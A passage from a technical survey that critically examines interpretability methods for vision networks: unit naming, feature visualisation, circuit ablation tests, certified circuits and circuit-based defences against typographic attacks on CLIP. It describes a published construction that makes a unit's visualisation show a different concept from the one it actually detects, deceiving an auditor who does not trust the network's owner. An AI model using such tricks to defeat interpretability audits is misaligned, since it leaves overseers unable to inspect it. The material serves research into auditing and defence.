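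### Whether the pictures help people predict a unit's response

If top images reveal what a unit responds to, they should help people predict its response to new images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then had to decide which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly.

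Participants were right 92% of the time with photographs as reference images and 82% with synthetic images optimised for the unit. They were also 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. Experts did no better than lay people. With a single reference image, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images, which is a reason to distrust any diagram that illustrates each unit with one picture.

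Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by taking the two test photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's activation range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the easy version with 767 units from nine models, including two vision transformers. Accuracy with photographs was about 80%, and newer architectures were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

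Zimmermann and colleagues then gave people less extreme test images for two of the models. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and with synthetic reference images it was close to chance. They argue that this was a fair test because the activations form a single hump that tapers off smoothly, with no separate peak of extreme images. But a single hump could still contain two meanings with overlapping ranges, like those of unit G in the earlier example, which had an activation of 6 for a dog and 7 for a truck.

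These experiments used networks from 2022 or earlier, but *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) found a similar weakness in automatic names. Crowd workers judged whether the named concept was present in 90 images per unit, for five naming methods and 200 units. Methods that used only the top images tended to produce names that were too specific and didn't describe lower activations.

### Feature visualisations that mislead

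Optimised images have a further problem, which is that a network may process them differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, exploited this to make a unit's optimised image show something unrelated to its normal behaviour. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and D to doughnuts. They added a classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image, and combined the three into a new unit A. With a large constant $k$, the arrangement amounts to

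$$A=\max(0,\;D-kE)+\max\big(0,\;F-k(1-E)\big)$$

For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. For an optimised image, E is 0 and A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but optimising an image for it produces a doughnut. When the researchers used this method to alter the optimised images for all of InceptionV1's output units, the model's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method made the optimised images for all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical, with no change in accuracy.

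These tricks require access to the network, so they mainly matter to an auditor who doesn't trust the network's owner. Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They optimised an image for each class and compared its activations with those for photographs of the same class. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the two were about as similar as activations for photographs of different classes. The maximum-activation path for an optimised image of a cat would probably differ in many units from the path for a photograph of a cat. The test covered only output units, so images optimised for hidden units might produce activations closer to those for photographs. The researchers recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis.

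They also proved that knowing where a unit reaches its maximum and minimum generally isn't enough to predict its other activations. For example, let $x$ be the amount of blue in an image, from 0 to 1, and suppose one unit outputs $x$ and another outputs $x^{10}$. Both are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, but at $x=0.7$ the first outputs 0.7 and the second about 0.03. For the same reason, knowing which photographs activate a unit most generally isn't enough to predict how it responds to others.

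### Checking a name with new images

A more direct approach is to create new pictures of the named concept and see whether they activate the unit. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, published such a method in March 2026 under the name SIEVE. They applied it mainly to the second-to-last layer:

1. **Select.** Divide the 99th percentile of a unit's activations by their median, and keep the unit only if the ratio exceeds a threshold, set to 10. A unit with values of 2 and 0.1 has a ratio of 20 and stays, while one with values of 2 and 1 drops out. Take the top 20 images for each remaining unit.
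2. **Hypothesize.** Crop the images around the highest activation and cluster the crops, so that a unit with several meanings can have several names. For each cluster, choose the two phrases from a fixed list that CLIP rates as most similar to the crops.
3. **Verify.** Give each phrase to a text-to-image generator and measure how many of the resulting pictures activate the unit strongly.

The last step gives the activation rate:

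$$AR=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf 1\{a(x)>T\}$$

Here $D$ is the set of generated pictures, $a(x)$ is the unit's activation and $T$ is the activation level that only 1% of the reference images exceed. For unit 162 of ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Their activation rates were 0.26 and 0.98, respectively, so the method kept only "curly dense coat".

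The table gives the average activation rate for ResNet-50, including versions of SIEVE with one step left out.

| Method | Mean activation rate |
|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 45.01% |
| MILAN | 46.10% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.91% |
| SIEVE without verification | 72.87% |
| SIEVE without selection | 77.90% |
| SIEVE without clustering | 81.52% |
| SIEVE | 86.29% |

Ji and colleagues describe the full result as about 1.5 times that of the best earlier method. But verification discards every name with a below-average rate and then averages the rates of the rest. If four names had rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, their average would be 0.6. Discarding the last two would raise it to 0.85 without improving any name.

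It is fairer to compare 72.87% with 57.91%, which makes the first figure about 1.26 times the second. Even this comparison may favour SIEVE, because its selection step leaves out units with no clear preference, and Ji and colleagues don't say whether the other methods' averages cover the same units. On the output units, whose correct names are known, SIEVE and CLIP-Dissect score almost the same. With the same word list, the names' average similarity to the class labels was 0.7914 for SIEVE and 0.7868 for CLIP-Dissect.

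Discarding bad names still helps someone reading a path, since a blank is better than a wrong label. However, the image generator can also cause a low rate. SIEVE's average was 75.45% for a network trained on satellite images, compared with 84.40% for one trained on ordinary scenes, and the pictures generated for the satellite network looked little like aerial photographs.

A high rate shows that pictures of the concept activate the unit, but it doesn't show what else activates it. If the peacock unit actually responds to blue, generated peacocks will still activate it, and the name "peacock" will pass. The test is better at rejecting names that are too broad. If the unit does detect peacocks, the name "blue" would fail because most blue things aren't peacocks. Generating white peacocks and blue cars would show whether the unit responds to peacocks or to blue, but SIEVE doesn't generate such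 contrasting images.

Other tests based on generated images have related weaknesses. *CoSy* (2024) takes the difference between a unit's average activation on generated images and its average on ordinary photographs, then divides it by the standard deviation for the photographs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports that several common scores, including the difference in mean activation, fail simple sanity checks with missing or extra concept labels. *LINE* (2026) also finds names using generated images, with a language model revising each name over several rounds, so a high CoSy score for one of these names is weaker evidence than a high score from an independent kind of test.

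### Errors along a path

A path with one unit in each of five layers needs five names. If each name is right with probability 0.8, and the errors are independent, the probability that all five are right is $0.8^5\approx0.33$. The 0.8 is an assumed value used for illustration, and the result depends heavily on independence. It would be 0.8 if the errors always occurred together, and zero if no path ever had more than one wrong name.

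Oikarinen and Weng reported scores of 0.815, 0.670, 0.550, 0.640 and 0.695 for five layers of ResNet-50. Their product is 0.13, although the scores include half marks and measure only whether a name fits a unit's top ten images.

Naming errors on real paths are unlikely to be independent, because a naming tool tends to repeat its mistakes and GCC links units only if they share enough top images. If the tool gives the name "underwater" to a unit that responds to blue, it may well give the next unit a similar name for the same reason. The names along the path then all relate to water, and this consistency makes them more convincing but no more accurate.

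A conclusion may depend on only some of the names. For example, the claim that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them depends on whether the unit called "snow" responds to snow or to any white background. That name is worth testing first, using pictures of snow in shadow and of white walls.

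## Testing whether a path carries the decision

A path can have correct names and still have nothing to do with the network's answer. Suppose someone has checked that the units on a path respond to snow, fur and a muzzle. The network may have reached the label "wolf" by another route. Four tests, in this order, can find out:

1. Remove the path and leave everything else in place. If the answer changes, the network needed something on the path.
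2. Keep the path and remove everything else. If the answer survives, the path is enough to produce it.
3. Remove comparable units that aren't on the path. If they do as much damage, the path isn't special.
4. Repeat the tests on other images, to see whether the path belongs to the class or only to the pictures that produced it.

The first test checks for necessity and the second for sufficiency, and neither implies the other. For example, removing all 64 channels of InceptionV1's first layer would ruin every prediction, but those channels alone can't recognise a wolf. The whole network passes both tests trivially, so a result means little unless the paper also reports how much of the network the path contains.

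### Testing the lines as well as the units

Most tests in vision act on units. Keeping a unit preserves everything it sends to later units, including through connections that the path doesn't show. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures how much this matters in five small language models by computing each circuit's accuracy twice, once with every connection that leaves a selected component and once with only the connections in the circuit. Keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A path can therefore seem sufficient because of connections it leaves out.

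Keeping only the drawn lines also exposes gaps in a circuit. A gradient method such as EAP-IG ranks each connection separately, so its top-ranked connections may not join up, and a broken path carries no signal. In the larger of these language models, EAP-IG circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy. Circuits of the same size from ACDC, the step-by-step search that Vi-CD adapts to images, kept 79% to 99%. Such gaps may partly explain why EAP-IG did so badly against Vi-CD.

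### What to put in a removed unit's place

Removing a unit means replacing its activation with a value that doesn't depend on the image. The usual choices are zero, the unit's mean over a set of reference images, and its value on another image. These can give very different results, as the small network from earlier shows. In that network, D = B + 0.5C. We add a unit F = max(0, 6 − A) that counts against the class, so the logit is D − F. A always lies between 7 and 9, so F is zero for every real image and the logit is 6. The table shows how much the logit drops, with the replacement value in brackets.

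| Unit | Set to zero | Set to its mean | Set to its value from another image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 8 | 6 | 0 (8) | 0 (7) |
| B = 5 | 5 | 4.5 (0.5) | 4 (1) |
| C = 2 | 1 | 0 (2) | 0 (2) |

Zeroing A has the largest effect of the three units, but only because it gives the later layers an activation that they never normally receive. On real images, A never falls below 7, and between 7 and 9 it has no effect on the logit. For B, the three methods roughly agree. For C, zeroing measures how much the unit adds to the logit, which is 1, while the other two methods measure whether it helps to distinguish this image from others, which it doesn't.

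The same problem occurs in transformers. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all components share the residual stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can push later ones outside their usual range. The researchers had to keep more components to maintain performance when they replaced the others with zeros instead of means.

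According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), replacing an activation with its mean or its value from another input removes only the information that varies across the reference set. In vision, the test result therefore depends on the choice of reference images. If the mean comes from wolf photographs and nearly all of them show snow, setting the snow unit to its mean leaves the evidence of snow in place. A mean over all ImageNet classes would remove most of it.

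*Circuit Breaking* (2023) recommends the mean, arguing that it is the best general estimate of a value that later layers can't see. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), however, reports that in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, zeroing channels did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. This is likely because zero is a normal value for many ReLU units. A unit that outputs 10 for one image in ten and zero for the rest has a mean of 1, which it never produces.

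A value from another image is always one the unit can produce, but it may add evidence for what that image shows. Replacing car activations with those from a picture of bananas removes evidence for a car and may add evidence for bananas. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this added evidence spoofing and separates it from the loss of information. To keep spoofing small, it measures the best performance the model can reach with the component's value held constant.

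A simpler precaution is to run the test with two kinds of replacement. Li and Subramani (2026) zeroed parts of five language models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, then repeated the experiments using mean values instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions.

### Controls that remove a similar amount

Removing almost anything from a network does some damage. Li and Subramani therefore compare each circuit with a random control from outside it that has the same number of attention heads and the same number of MLP blocks. They define necessity as

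$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{control removed}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{circuit removed}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{intact}}}$$

If a model scores 80% intact, 70% without the control and 30% without the circuit, its necessity is (70 − 30)/80 = 0.5.

Control sets of units should match the path in layers, number of units and size of activations. The Granular Concept Circuits paper reports matching only the number of units. Drawing many matched controls also shows how much the damage from disabling units varies by chance.

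In ReLU networks, even equal activations can be misleading, because rescaling a unit's weights can make its activation arbitrarily large without changing the network's output. One can instead match units on their activation multiplied by the overall size of their outgoing weights. Rescaling doesn't change this product, which roughly measures how much signal is lost when a unit is removed.

A control intervention can itself have a substantial effect. Żukowska and colleagues tried to stop CLIP from matching harmless pictures with captions that contained added danger words by altering activations along circuits for three kinds of weapon. This lowered the mismatch rate from 11.68% to about 5%. Altering the same number of random edges lowered it to about 9%, so more than a third of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

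Random units are also a weak baseline. In the CatFish comparison, choosing the most active units did far better than choosing units at random. A more elaborate method should therefore also have to beat a maximum-activation path of the same size.

### Units that can replace each other

Removing units one at a time can miss every unit that matters. If units P and Q both have an activation of 1 and the output is min(1, P + Q), either unit alone keeps the output at 1. An output of max(0, P + Q − 1), by contrast, requires both.

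| Units left active | min(1, P + Q) | max(0, P + Q − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1 | 1 |
| Q only | 1 | 0 |
| P only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

When either P or Q alone is enough to keep the output at 1, removing one unit at a time and activation times gradient both give each unit a score of zero, as with the capped units in earlier examples. Yet removing both units takes the output from 1 to 0.

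Restoring units instead of removing them solves this case. With both units removed, restoring either one raises the output from 0 to 1, which shows that unit's contribution. When the output needs both units, restoring only one has no effect, but removing one reveals its contribution. Using both tests therefore detects both arrangements.

With more units, testing every combination is infeasible. ViT-Base's 36,864 units form about 679 million pairs, not counting larger groups. A faster check is to remove the whole path at once and compare the drop with the sum of the drops from removing each unit alone. In the example where either unit is enough, the joint drop is 1 and the sum is 0, which suggests that the units can replace each other. When the output needs both units, the joint drop is 1 and the sum is 2.

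A replacement may also be inactive until the original path is removed. Suppose the output is P + Q, where Q = max(0, 1 − P), and P = 1 on the original image. Q is then 0, so P produces the whole output. But removing P raises Q to 1, and the output doesn't change. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence of this in language models, where some attention heads contribute more after researchers disable others. An unchanged output therefore shows that the network can produce it without the path, but not that the path was inactive on the original image.

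### Other images of the same class and of other classes

Testing a path on new photographs of the same class shows whether it applies beyond the examples that produced it, and testing it on other classes shows whether it is specific to that class. If removing a zebra path also stops the network from recognising trucks, the path may contain components that every class needs.

Li and Subramani used six language tasks to test whether examples of the same task share a circuit and whether removing that circuit hurts the task more than removing another task's circuit. For each task, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples, kept the parts that appeared in at least half of those circuits, and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the shared set typically covered 88.6% of an example's circuit, but removing a task's own circuit lowered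 accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. When the parts were single MLP units, the shared set typically covered only 3.9% of an example's circuit, but removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's.

In these models, coarse circuits recur across examples largely because the model uses them for every task. Fine circuits are specific to their task but barely recur. If vision transformers behave similarly, a Vi-CD circuit made of heads and MLP blocks may look stable without being specific to its class. A path of single units found on one photograph may barely recur on another photograph of the same animal.

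### Certified Circuits

Most selection methods return a single circuit and give no sign of how easily it could have been different. The method of repeated selection that Anani and colleagues published in February 2026, in *Certified Circuits*, addresses this. For ResNet-101, it works as follows:

1. Take 50 photographs of one ImageNet class.
2. Delete each photograph with probability 0.6, which leaves 20 on average.
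3. Run an ordinary selection method on the rest. It scores the 3,840 channels at the ends of the network's four main stages and keeps the same top fraction in each stage.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of 1,000 times and count how often each channel is selected.
5. Keep a channel if a statistical test shows that its true selection rate exceeds 95%, and reject it if its exclusion rate exceeds 95%. Otherwise, abstain and leave it out of the circuit.

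The repetition adds little time because the program stores each photograph's scores and reuses them. One circuit takes about 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single selection and nearly 17 minutes without the stored scores.

The guarantee comes from the random deletions. Suppose someone adds one photograph to the 50. Step 2 deletes it 60% of the time, and the remaining subsets are then no different from those of the original set. The new photograph can affect at most 40% of the votes, so a channel with over 95% of the votes still has over 55%, which is a majority. With deletion probability $p$ and threshold $\tau$, the number of changes that a channel's majority is certain to survive is

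$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, $r$ is 1. The main vision results therefore cover one added, deleted or replaced photograph out of 50. Deleting 99% of the photographs raises $r$ to 59, but with 50 photographs that leaves an average of half a photograph per run. With 1,000 photographs per class, circuits with this stronger guarantee still did better than ordinary ones.

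Anani and colleagues claim slightly more than this argument supports. They state in their theorem that the certified decision cannot change, but they prove only that the majority vote cannot change. Suppose a selection method always picks a channel unless the subset contains one odd photograph. Without that photograph in the set, the channel gets every vote. Adding it reduces the channel's share to 60%, so the procedure abstains and the circuit loses the channel. A single change still can't turn a certified inclusion into a certified exclusion.

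The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the network uses the channels, whether their names are right or which connections matter. The vision circuits include every connection between two certified channels. Repeated selection can't remove a misleading cue that nearly all the photographs share, such as the hands holding the fish in ImageNet's pictures of tench.

### How well the certified circuits performed

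Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 classes. To test each circuit, they set all channels outside it to zero at the ends of the four stages and measured how often the network correctly classified images of the circuit's class. The table shows the best accuracy over all circuit sizes for ResNet-101, with the share of channels kept in brackets. All the test sets except ImageNet itself contain images that differ from those used to find the circuits.

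| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70.0%) | 95% (33.6%) |
| ImageNet-A: photographs chosen because they fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40.0%) | 94% (34.2%) |
| OOD-CV: unusual settings, poses and weather | 20% | 73% (40.0%) | 93% (26.9%) |
| ImageNet-C: blurred photographs | 57% | 72% (70.0%) | 92% (41.6%) |
| ImageNet-O: objects outside the 1,000 classes | 81% | 93% (70.0%) | 98% (41.7%) |

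Certified circuits were smaller and more accurate on every set. Anani and colleagues conclude that the unstable channels were harmful, and their pictures partly support this. For digital watches, the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the excluded channels responded to hands and wrists.

It is hard to believe that deleting two-thirds of a network's channels raises its ability to recognise difficult photographs from 7% to 94%. The researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, as with the Vi-CD circuits, so a bias towards that class would raise its score.

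The ImageNet-O score strengthens this suspicion. The paper describes the dataset's objects as belonging to none of the 1,000 classes, so no answer can be right in the ordinary sense. The score presumably measures how often the network gives the class under which the dataset files an image, and a circuit that does so 98% of the time may be biased towards that class.

Two further choices favour high scores. The ImageNet test uses the same 50 photographs that produced the circuit, and the researchers report results for whichever circuit size scored best on each test set. Both choices also apply to ordinary circuits, so they don't explain why certified circuits did better.

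One comparison shows that the strict threshold matters. When Anani and colleagues used the same 1,000 runs but kept every channel with more than half the votes, accuracy was well below that of the certified circuits. Averaging over many runs therefore accounts for only part of the gain.

The results also depend on the score used to rank channels, which in the table is a gradient-based relevance score. When the researchers instead ranked channels by mean activation, the class-wide counterpart of a maximum-activation path, certification raised accuracy on ImageNet only from 80% to 82%, and on ImageNet-A from 20% to 36%. In ViT-B/16, where the method selected among the 768 output channels of each MLP block, the best accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points on any of the five sets. Even the smaller circuits have far too many channels to read as a path. A circuit with 33.6% of ResNet-101's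 candidate channels has about 1,290 of them.

### When repeated searches disagree

Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 photographs. They compared circuits for the same class using Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either one, and found values of 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.6, two circuits of 200 edges share 150. Two random sets of 200 edges from the model's 2,041 would score only about 0.05.

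This comparison with chance is essential because large circuits overlap even when they are unrelated. Two random sets that each contain 70% of a model's units have an expected Jaccard similarity of about 0.54.

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the disagreement to redundancy. They think the model contains several partly overlapping subnetworks that can perform the same function, and that each run finds one of them. They suggest treating the output of circuit discovery as a distribution over plausible circuits instead of a single true circuit.

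The rival explanation is that the search is unstable, because its result depends on the order in which it tests the edges. Żukowska and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in early choices can grow into large differences between circuits. They found that overlap rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 photographs to 128, which suggests that sampling noise causes some of the disagreement. But a larger sample could also help the search choose consistently between two equally good routes, so this result fits both explanations.

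An experiment could separate them. Take two circuits that disagree, test each on new photographs, and then keep only the edges they share. There are three informative outcomes:

- If each circuit works only on the photographs that produced it, the search has fitted its sample.
- If both circuits work on new photographs and the shared edges work just as well alone, the other edges are surplus that the search happened to keep.
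- If both circuits work but the shared edges fail, the other edges are alternative ways of doing the same job. This is what redundancy predicts. For an output of min(1, P + Q), one circuit might contain P and the other Q, and the shared part would contain neither.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a similar experiment on language models. The researchers extracted 75 circuits for a task that requires repeating a sequence of words, varying how common the words were. The circuits looked different but worked on each other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. By the criterion above, most of the differences between the circuits were surplus. Because a shared edge didn't have to appear in every group, this set could still include one of two interchangeable edges. The researchers also trained small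 models to follow two different rules and confirmed that their tests could detect separate mechanisms when these existed.

Other work on language models is less conclusive. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a modified search that finds more similar circuits across different samples of the data, with about the same faithfulness, which suggests that the search is a source of instability. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies choices such as the replacement value, the size threshold and the measure of success. The resulting circuits overlapped more than random ones of the same size, but their behaviour was almost uncorrelated, which is hard to reconcile with one shared mechanism.

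The choice of method can matter more than the sample. Li and Subramani compared two gradient-based methods and found that their circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23. Circuits from one of those methods for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56.

High agreement can also come from a narrow test. Anani and colleagues repeated their procedure 40 times per class and report an average overlap of 0.973, but only the random deletions changed between runs. Vi-CD's figure of 0.6 to 0.8 comes from runs on different photographs, which is a harder test, so the two numbers don't show which method is more stable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends measuring both the overlap between repeated circuits and how well they reproduce the model's behaviour. Circuits that share few edges but work equally well are a different problem from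 circuits that share most edges but work on different images.

### A checklist for a published path

- **Removal:** Does removing the whole path change the network's answer, or only lower a logit?
- **Sufficiency:** Does the answer survive when only the path remains, and how much of the network does the path contain?
- **Lines:** Did the researchers test the connections they drew, or keep everything that the selected units send on?
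- **Replacement values:** Does the result hold for zeros and for at least one value that the units normally take?
- **Controls:** Do the controls match the path's layers, number of units and activation size, and does the path beat the most active units?
- **Redundancy:** Did the researchers remove units together as well as one at a time?
- **Other images:** Does the path work on new images of the class, and how many false alarms does it cause on other classes?
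- **Repetition:** How much do circuits from fresh samples overlap, compared with random circuits of the same size?

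## Using paths to explain and correct mistakes

When a network gives a wrong answer, a path can suggest which units led to it and what to change. Suppose a classifier labels a husky in the snow "wolf", and the path includes a snow unit. The weakest claim is that the path describes the error, meaning that the snow unit did push the answer towards "wolf". A stronger claim is that switching off the snow unit corrects the error, so that the network answers "husky". An even stronger claim is that the correction works on new images, so that other huskies in snow are labelled "husky" and wolves in snow are still labelled "wolf".

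### A schipperke labelled "soccer ball"

In one example from Kwon and colleagues, ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as "soccer ball". The researchers extracted the photograph's granular concept circuits from the network's last residual block, then either set the circuits' units to zero or doubled their activations. After each change, they recorded how much the logit for "schipperke" rose.

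Silencing a circuit whose top images resembled soccer balls raised the logit, and so did doubling a circuit that the paper relates to schipperkes. The figure's caption describes the second circuit's images as black objects, so the name "dog" may be too specific.

Silencing a circuit and doubling it probably provide the same information. A channel in the last block contributes its average activation times a class weight to each logit. If a channel has an average of 2 and a weight of −0.5 for "schipperke", it contributes −1 to that logit. Setting the channel to zero raises the logit by 1, and doubling it lowers the logit by 1. At the block's output, silencing a circuit therefore helps exactly when its total contribution is negative, and doubling helps exactly when it is positive. The experiment shows which circuits counted for and against the right answer, including negative evidence that GCC's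 own links leave out.

Raising the logit for the right class may not correct the label. Suppose an image of a schipperke gets logits of 12 for "soccer ball" and 10 for "schipperke", and silencing the ball circuit raises the "schipperke" logit to 11. The label changes only if the "soccer ball" logit also falls below 11. Kwon and colleagues report the gain for the true class, but not the new label. They also needed to know the true class to decide which circuits to silence and which to double. With many circuits to choose from, there will almost always be some that raise the right logit by chance.

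The example therefore describes one error, traced through the end of one network. It doesn't demonstrate a correction or include tests on other photographs of schipperkes.

### Concepts shared between classes

A correction for one class can affect others if they share a circuit. Kwon and colleagues found that photographs of tanks, minibuses and moving vans share a circuit for wheels, and that those of a daisy and a peacock share one for a radiating pattern. Switching off the wheel circuit to stop the network from misclassifying a tank as a minibus might also make it worse at recognising moving vans.

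Shared circuits can also narrow the search for the cause of a mistake. Wheels are unlikely to explain why a network confuses a minibus with a moving van, since both have them, so it makes more sense to start with the circuits that the two images don't share. Kwon and colleagues didn't try this. They observed the shared circuits without changing them, so their examples show which circuits the classes share but don't explain any particular error.

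Classes also seem to commonly share circuit edges in CLIP. Żukowska and colleagues searched for circuits that tell two classes apart, and found that most of the edges also belonged to the circuits for both individual classes. Their method makes this overlap more likely, because it counts an edge as part of a class's circuit if it appeared in any of the repeated searches for that class. But the overlap is still a reason to check other classes after changing a circuit.

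### Flowers labelled "bee"

Cao and colleagues used NeurFlow, which groups units that share a concept, to investigate why ResNet50 labels some images "bee" when they contain no bees. Younghyun Kim and colleagues had earlier generated captions for images that the network labelled "bee" and noticed that the captions often mentioned flower petals. This suggested that the network uses petals as evidence for bees, but the captions couldn't confirm it.

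Cao and colleagues found three groups of units in the last block, which they named "pink petals", "green background" and "bee". To measure how strongly a group responds to a piece of an image $v$, they divide each unit's activation by the highest value it reaches over the dataset and take the geometric mean:

$$M(v)=\Big(\prod_{s=1}^{n}\frac{|a_s(v)|}{\max a_s}\Big)^{1/n}$$

The score is meant to be high only when the whole group is active. If five units are each at 80% of their maximum, the score is 0.8. If one of them falls to zero, the score also falls to zero, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.64. Because a single unusual unit can distort the score, Cao and colleagues use only the five units closest to the group's centre.

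Most of the images wrongly labelled "bee" scored highly for petals and green background. When the researchers switched off all the units for either concept, the probabilities changed sharply and the network no longer predicted "bee". Switching off random units had a negligible effect.

The size of the effect isn't very surprising. NeurFlow selected these units (up to 16) because they contributed most to the "bee" logit, and in the last block those contributions are simply activations times weights. Removing large positive contributions has to lower the logit. Cao and colleagues report consistent results in other layers and classes, where the calculation is less direct.

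Their check on the names is more informative. For each group, they looked for the images whose "bee" logit fell most when they switched that group off, and these images contained the feature in the group's name. A group called "petals" that responded to something else would probably have failed this test.

They also compared NeurFlow with NeuCEPT, the method that searches for units with the most information about the output. For each of three classes, they took a misclassified image and switched off the two highest-scoring groups from each method. For "bald eagle" and "great white shark", switching off NeuCEPT's groups had no effect on the predicted probabilities, while switching off NeurFlow's groups changed them substantially, even though those groups contained fewer units. For "bee", both methods changed the prediction.

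This is good evidence that petals and greenery contributed to the errors. It is weaker evidence that the errors were corrected, because an answer other than "bee" can still be wrong. Cao and colleagues don't report how well the network recognised real bees with the petal group switched off. Bees often appear on flowers, and a unit in NeurFlow can belong to several groups, so switching the group off could make the network much worse at recognising bees. They also don't report how often the network correctly classifies flowers without bees, which would show how much the petals raise the risk of an error.

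### Misleading words on traffic lights

Written words in an image can mislead CLIP. For example, it may label an apple "iPod" if someone tapes a paper with that word to the apple. Researchers call this a typographic attack. Rajaram and colleagues tested whether removing a circuit could prevent it in a simple case, where CLIP had to classify a traffic light as red or green.

The researchers collected three kinds of images: real traffic lights, ImageNet photographs with "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" written across them, and traffic lights with text that named the wrong colour. They used 50 images to find the circuits and 100 to test them. After using Cross-Layer Attribution to identify a circuit that detects the text, they set every unit in it to zero and held all other units at their original activations.

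After pruning, CLIP's accuracy on lights with the wrong text rose from 3% to 87%. Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, so the original model was following the text almost every time. A pruned model that could neither read the text nor detect the light's colour would also score about 50%, so CLIP must still have been able to detect the colour.

The researchers pruned 6% of the edges in CLIP's layer 3, which may be a larger intervention than it sounds. If the 6% counts pairs of selected units in neighbouring layers, and the circuit includes the same share of units in each layer, that share is about a quarter, since 0.245² is about 0.06.

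*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) defines the aim of this kind of defence as the most robustness for the least loss of ability on clean images, achieved by changing as few parts of the model as possible. Rajaram and colleagues call their intervention minimally destructive but don't report the pruned model's accuracy on traffic lights without text. This matters because a rule that reversed CLIP's answers would score 97% on the attacked images and fail on nearly all the images without text.

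The experiment supports a correction that works on images not used to find the circuit, but those images contained the same two phrases and the same kind of object. Rajaram and colleagues tried three layers and various circuit widths, and if they chose the best combination using the test images, the 87% figure is somewhat optimistic. The experiment does not show whether removing the circuit would help with the apple.

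### Blocking text on its way to the class token

Later defences target text more generally. *Dyslexify* (2025) describes one whose circuits contain only attention heads. To find where CLIP picks up information about text, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations in each layer. Attention layers seemed to add this information to the class token, while MLP layers seemed to remove or obscure it.

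The defence then switches off the chosen heads' effect on the class token but not on other positions. CLIP computes its answer from the class token, so the text in the patches does not affect the answer unless another head passes it to the class token.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) argues that Dyslexify's search, which relies on attention weights, becomes noisier in deeper models. The paper proposes a competing method, but its objection is plausible because a high attention weight shows where a head takes information from, not how much that information affects the answer.

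### Steering along a Vi-CD circuit

Żukowska and colleagues used Vi-CD circuits to reduce the effect of misleading text without switching off whole components. They used a version of OpenCLIP that cuts images into 32 × 32 pixel patches, and added misleading words to ImageNet photographs in three layouts: one large text that left most of the object visible, many small texts, and text around the border.

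To find each circuit, they used the image with text as the original and the same image without text as the corrupted version, so the remaining edges carry what the text adds. They tried 29 words and kept 13 that worked well as attacks. With large text, "orange" misled the model on 56.5% of images and "projectile" on none.

They then estimated the direction in which text shifts the output of each component in the circuit. For pairs of images with and without text, they scaled each output to a length of one, subtracted the version without text from the version with it, and averaged the differences. This gives a direction $v_p$ for each position $p$. When the model processes a new image, the method changes the component's output $h_p$ as follows:

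$$c_p=\frac{h_p\cdot v_p}{\lVert v_p\rVert^2+\varepsilon},\qquad h_p^{\text{steered}}=h_p-\alpha\,\max(0,c_p)\,v_p$$

The number $c_p$ measures how far the output points in the text direction, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose $h_p$ is (3, 4) and $v_p$ is (0, 2). Then $c_p$ is 8/4 = 2, and at full strength ($\alpha=1$) the method subtracts (0, 4), which leaves (3, 0). At half strength, it leaves (3, 2). If $h_p$ were (3, −4), $c_p$ would be negative and the method would change nothing. An image without text should therefore lose little, as long as its content doesn't point in the text direction.

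The table gives the average results before and after steering. An attack succeeds if the model's top answer is the written word.

| Layout | Attack success | Accuracy on images with text | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large text | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
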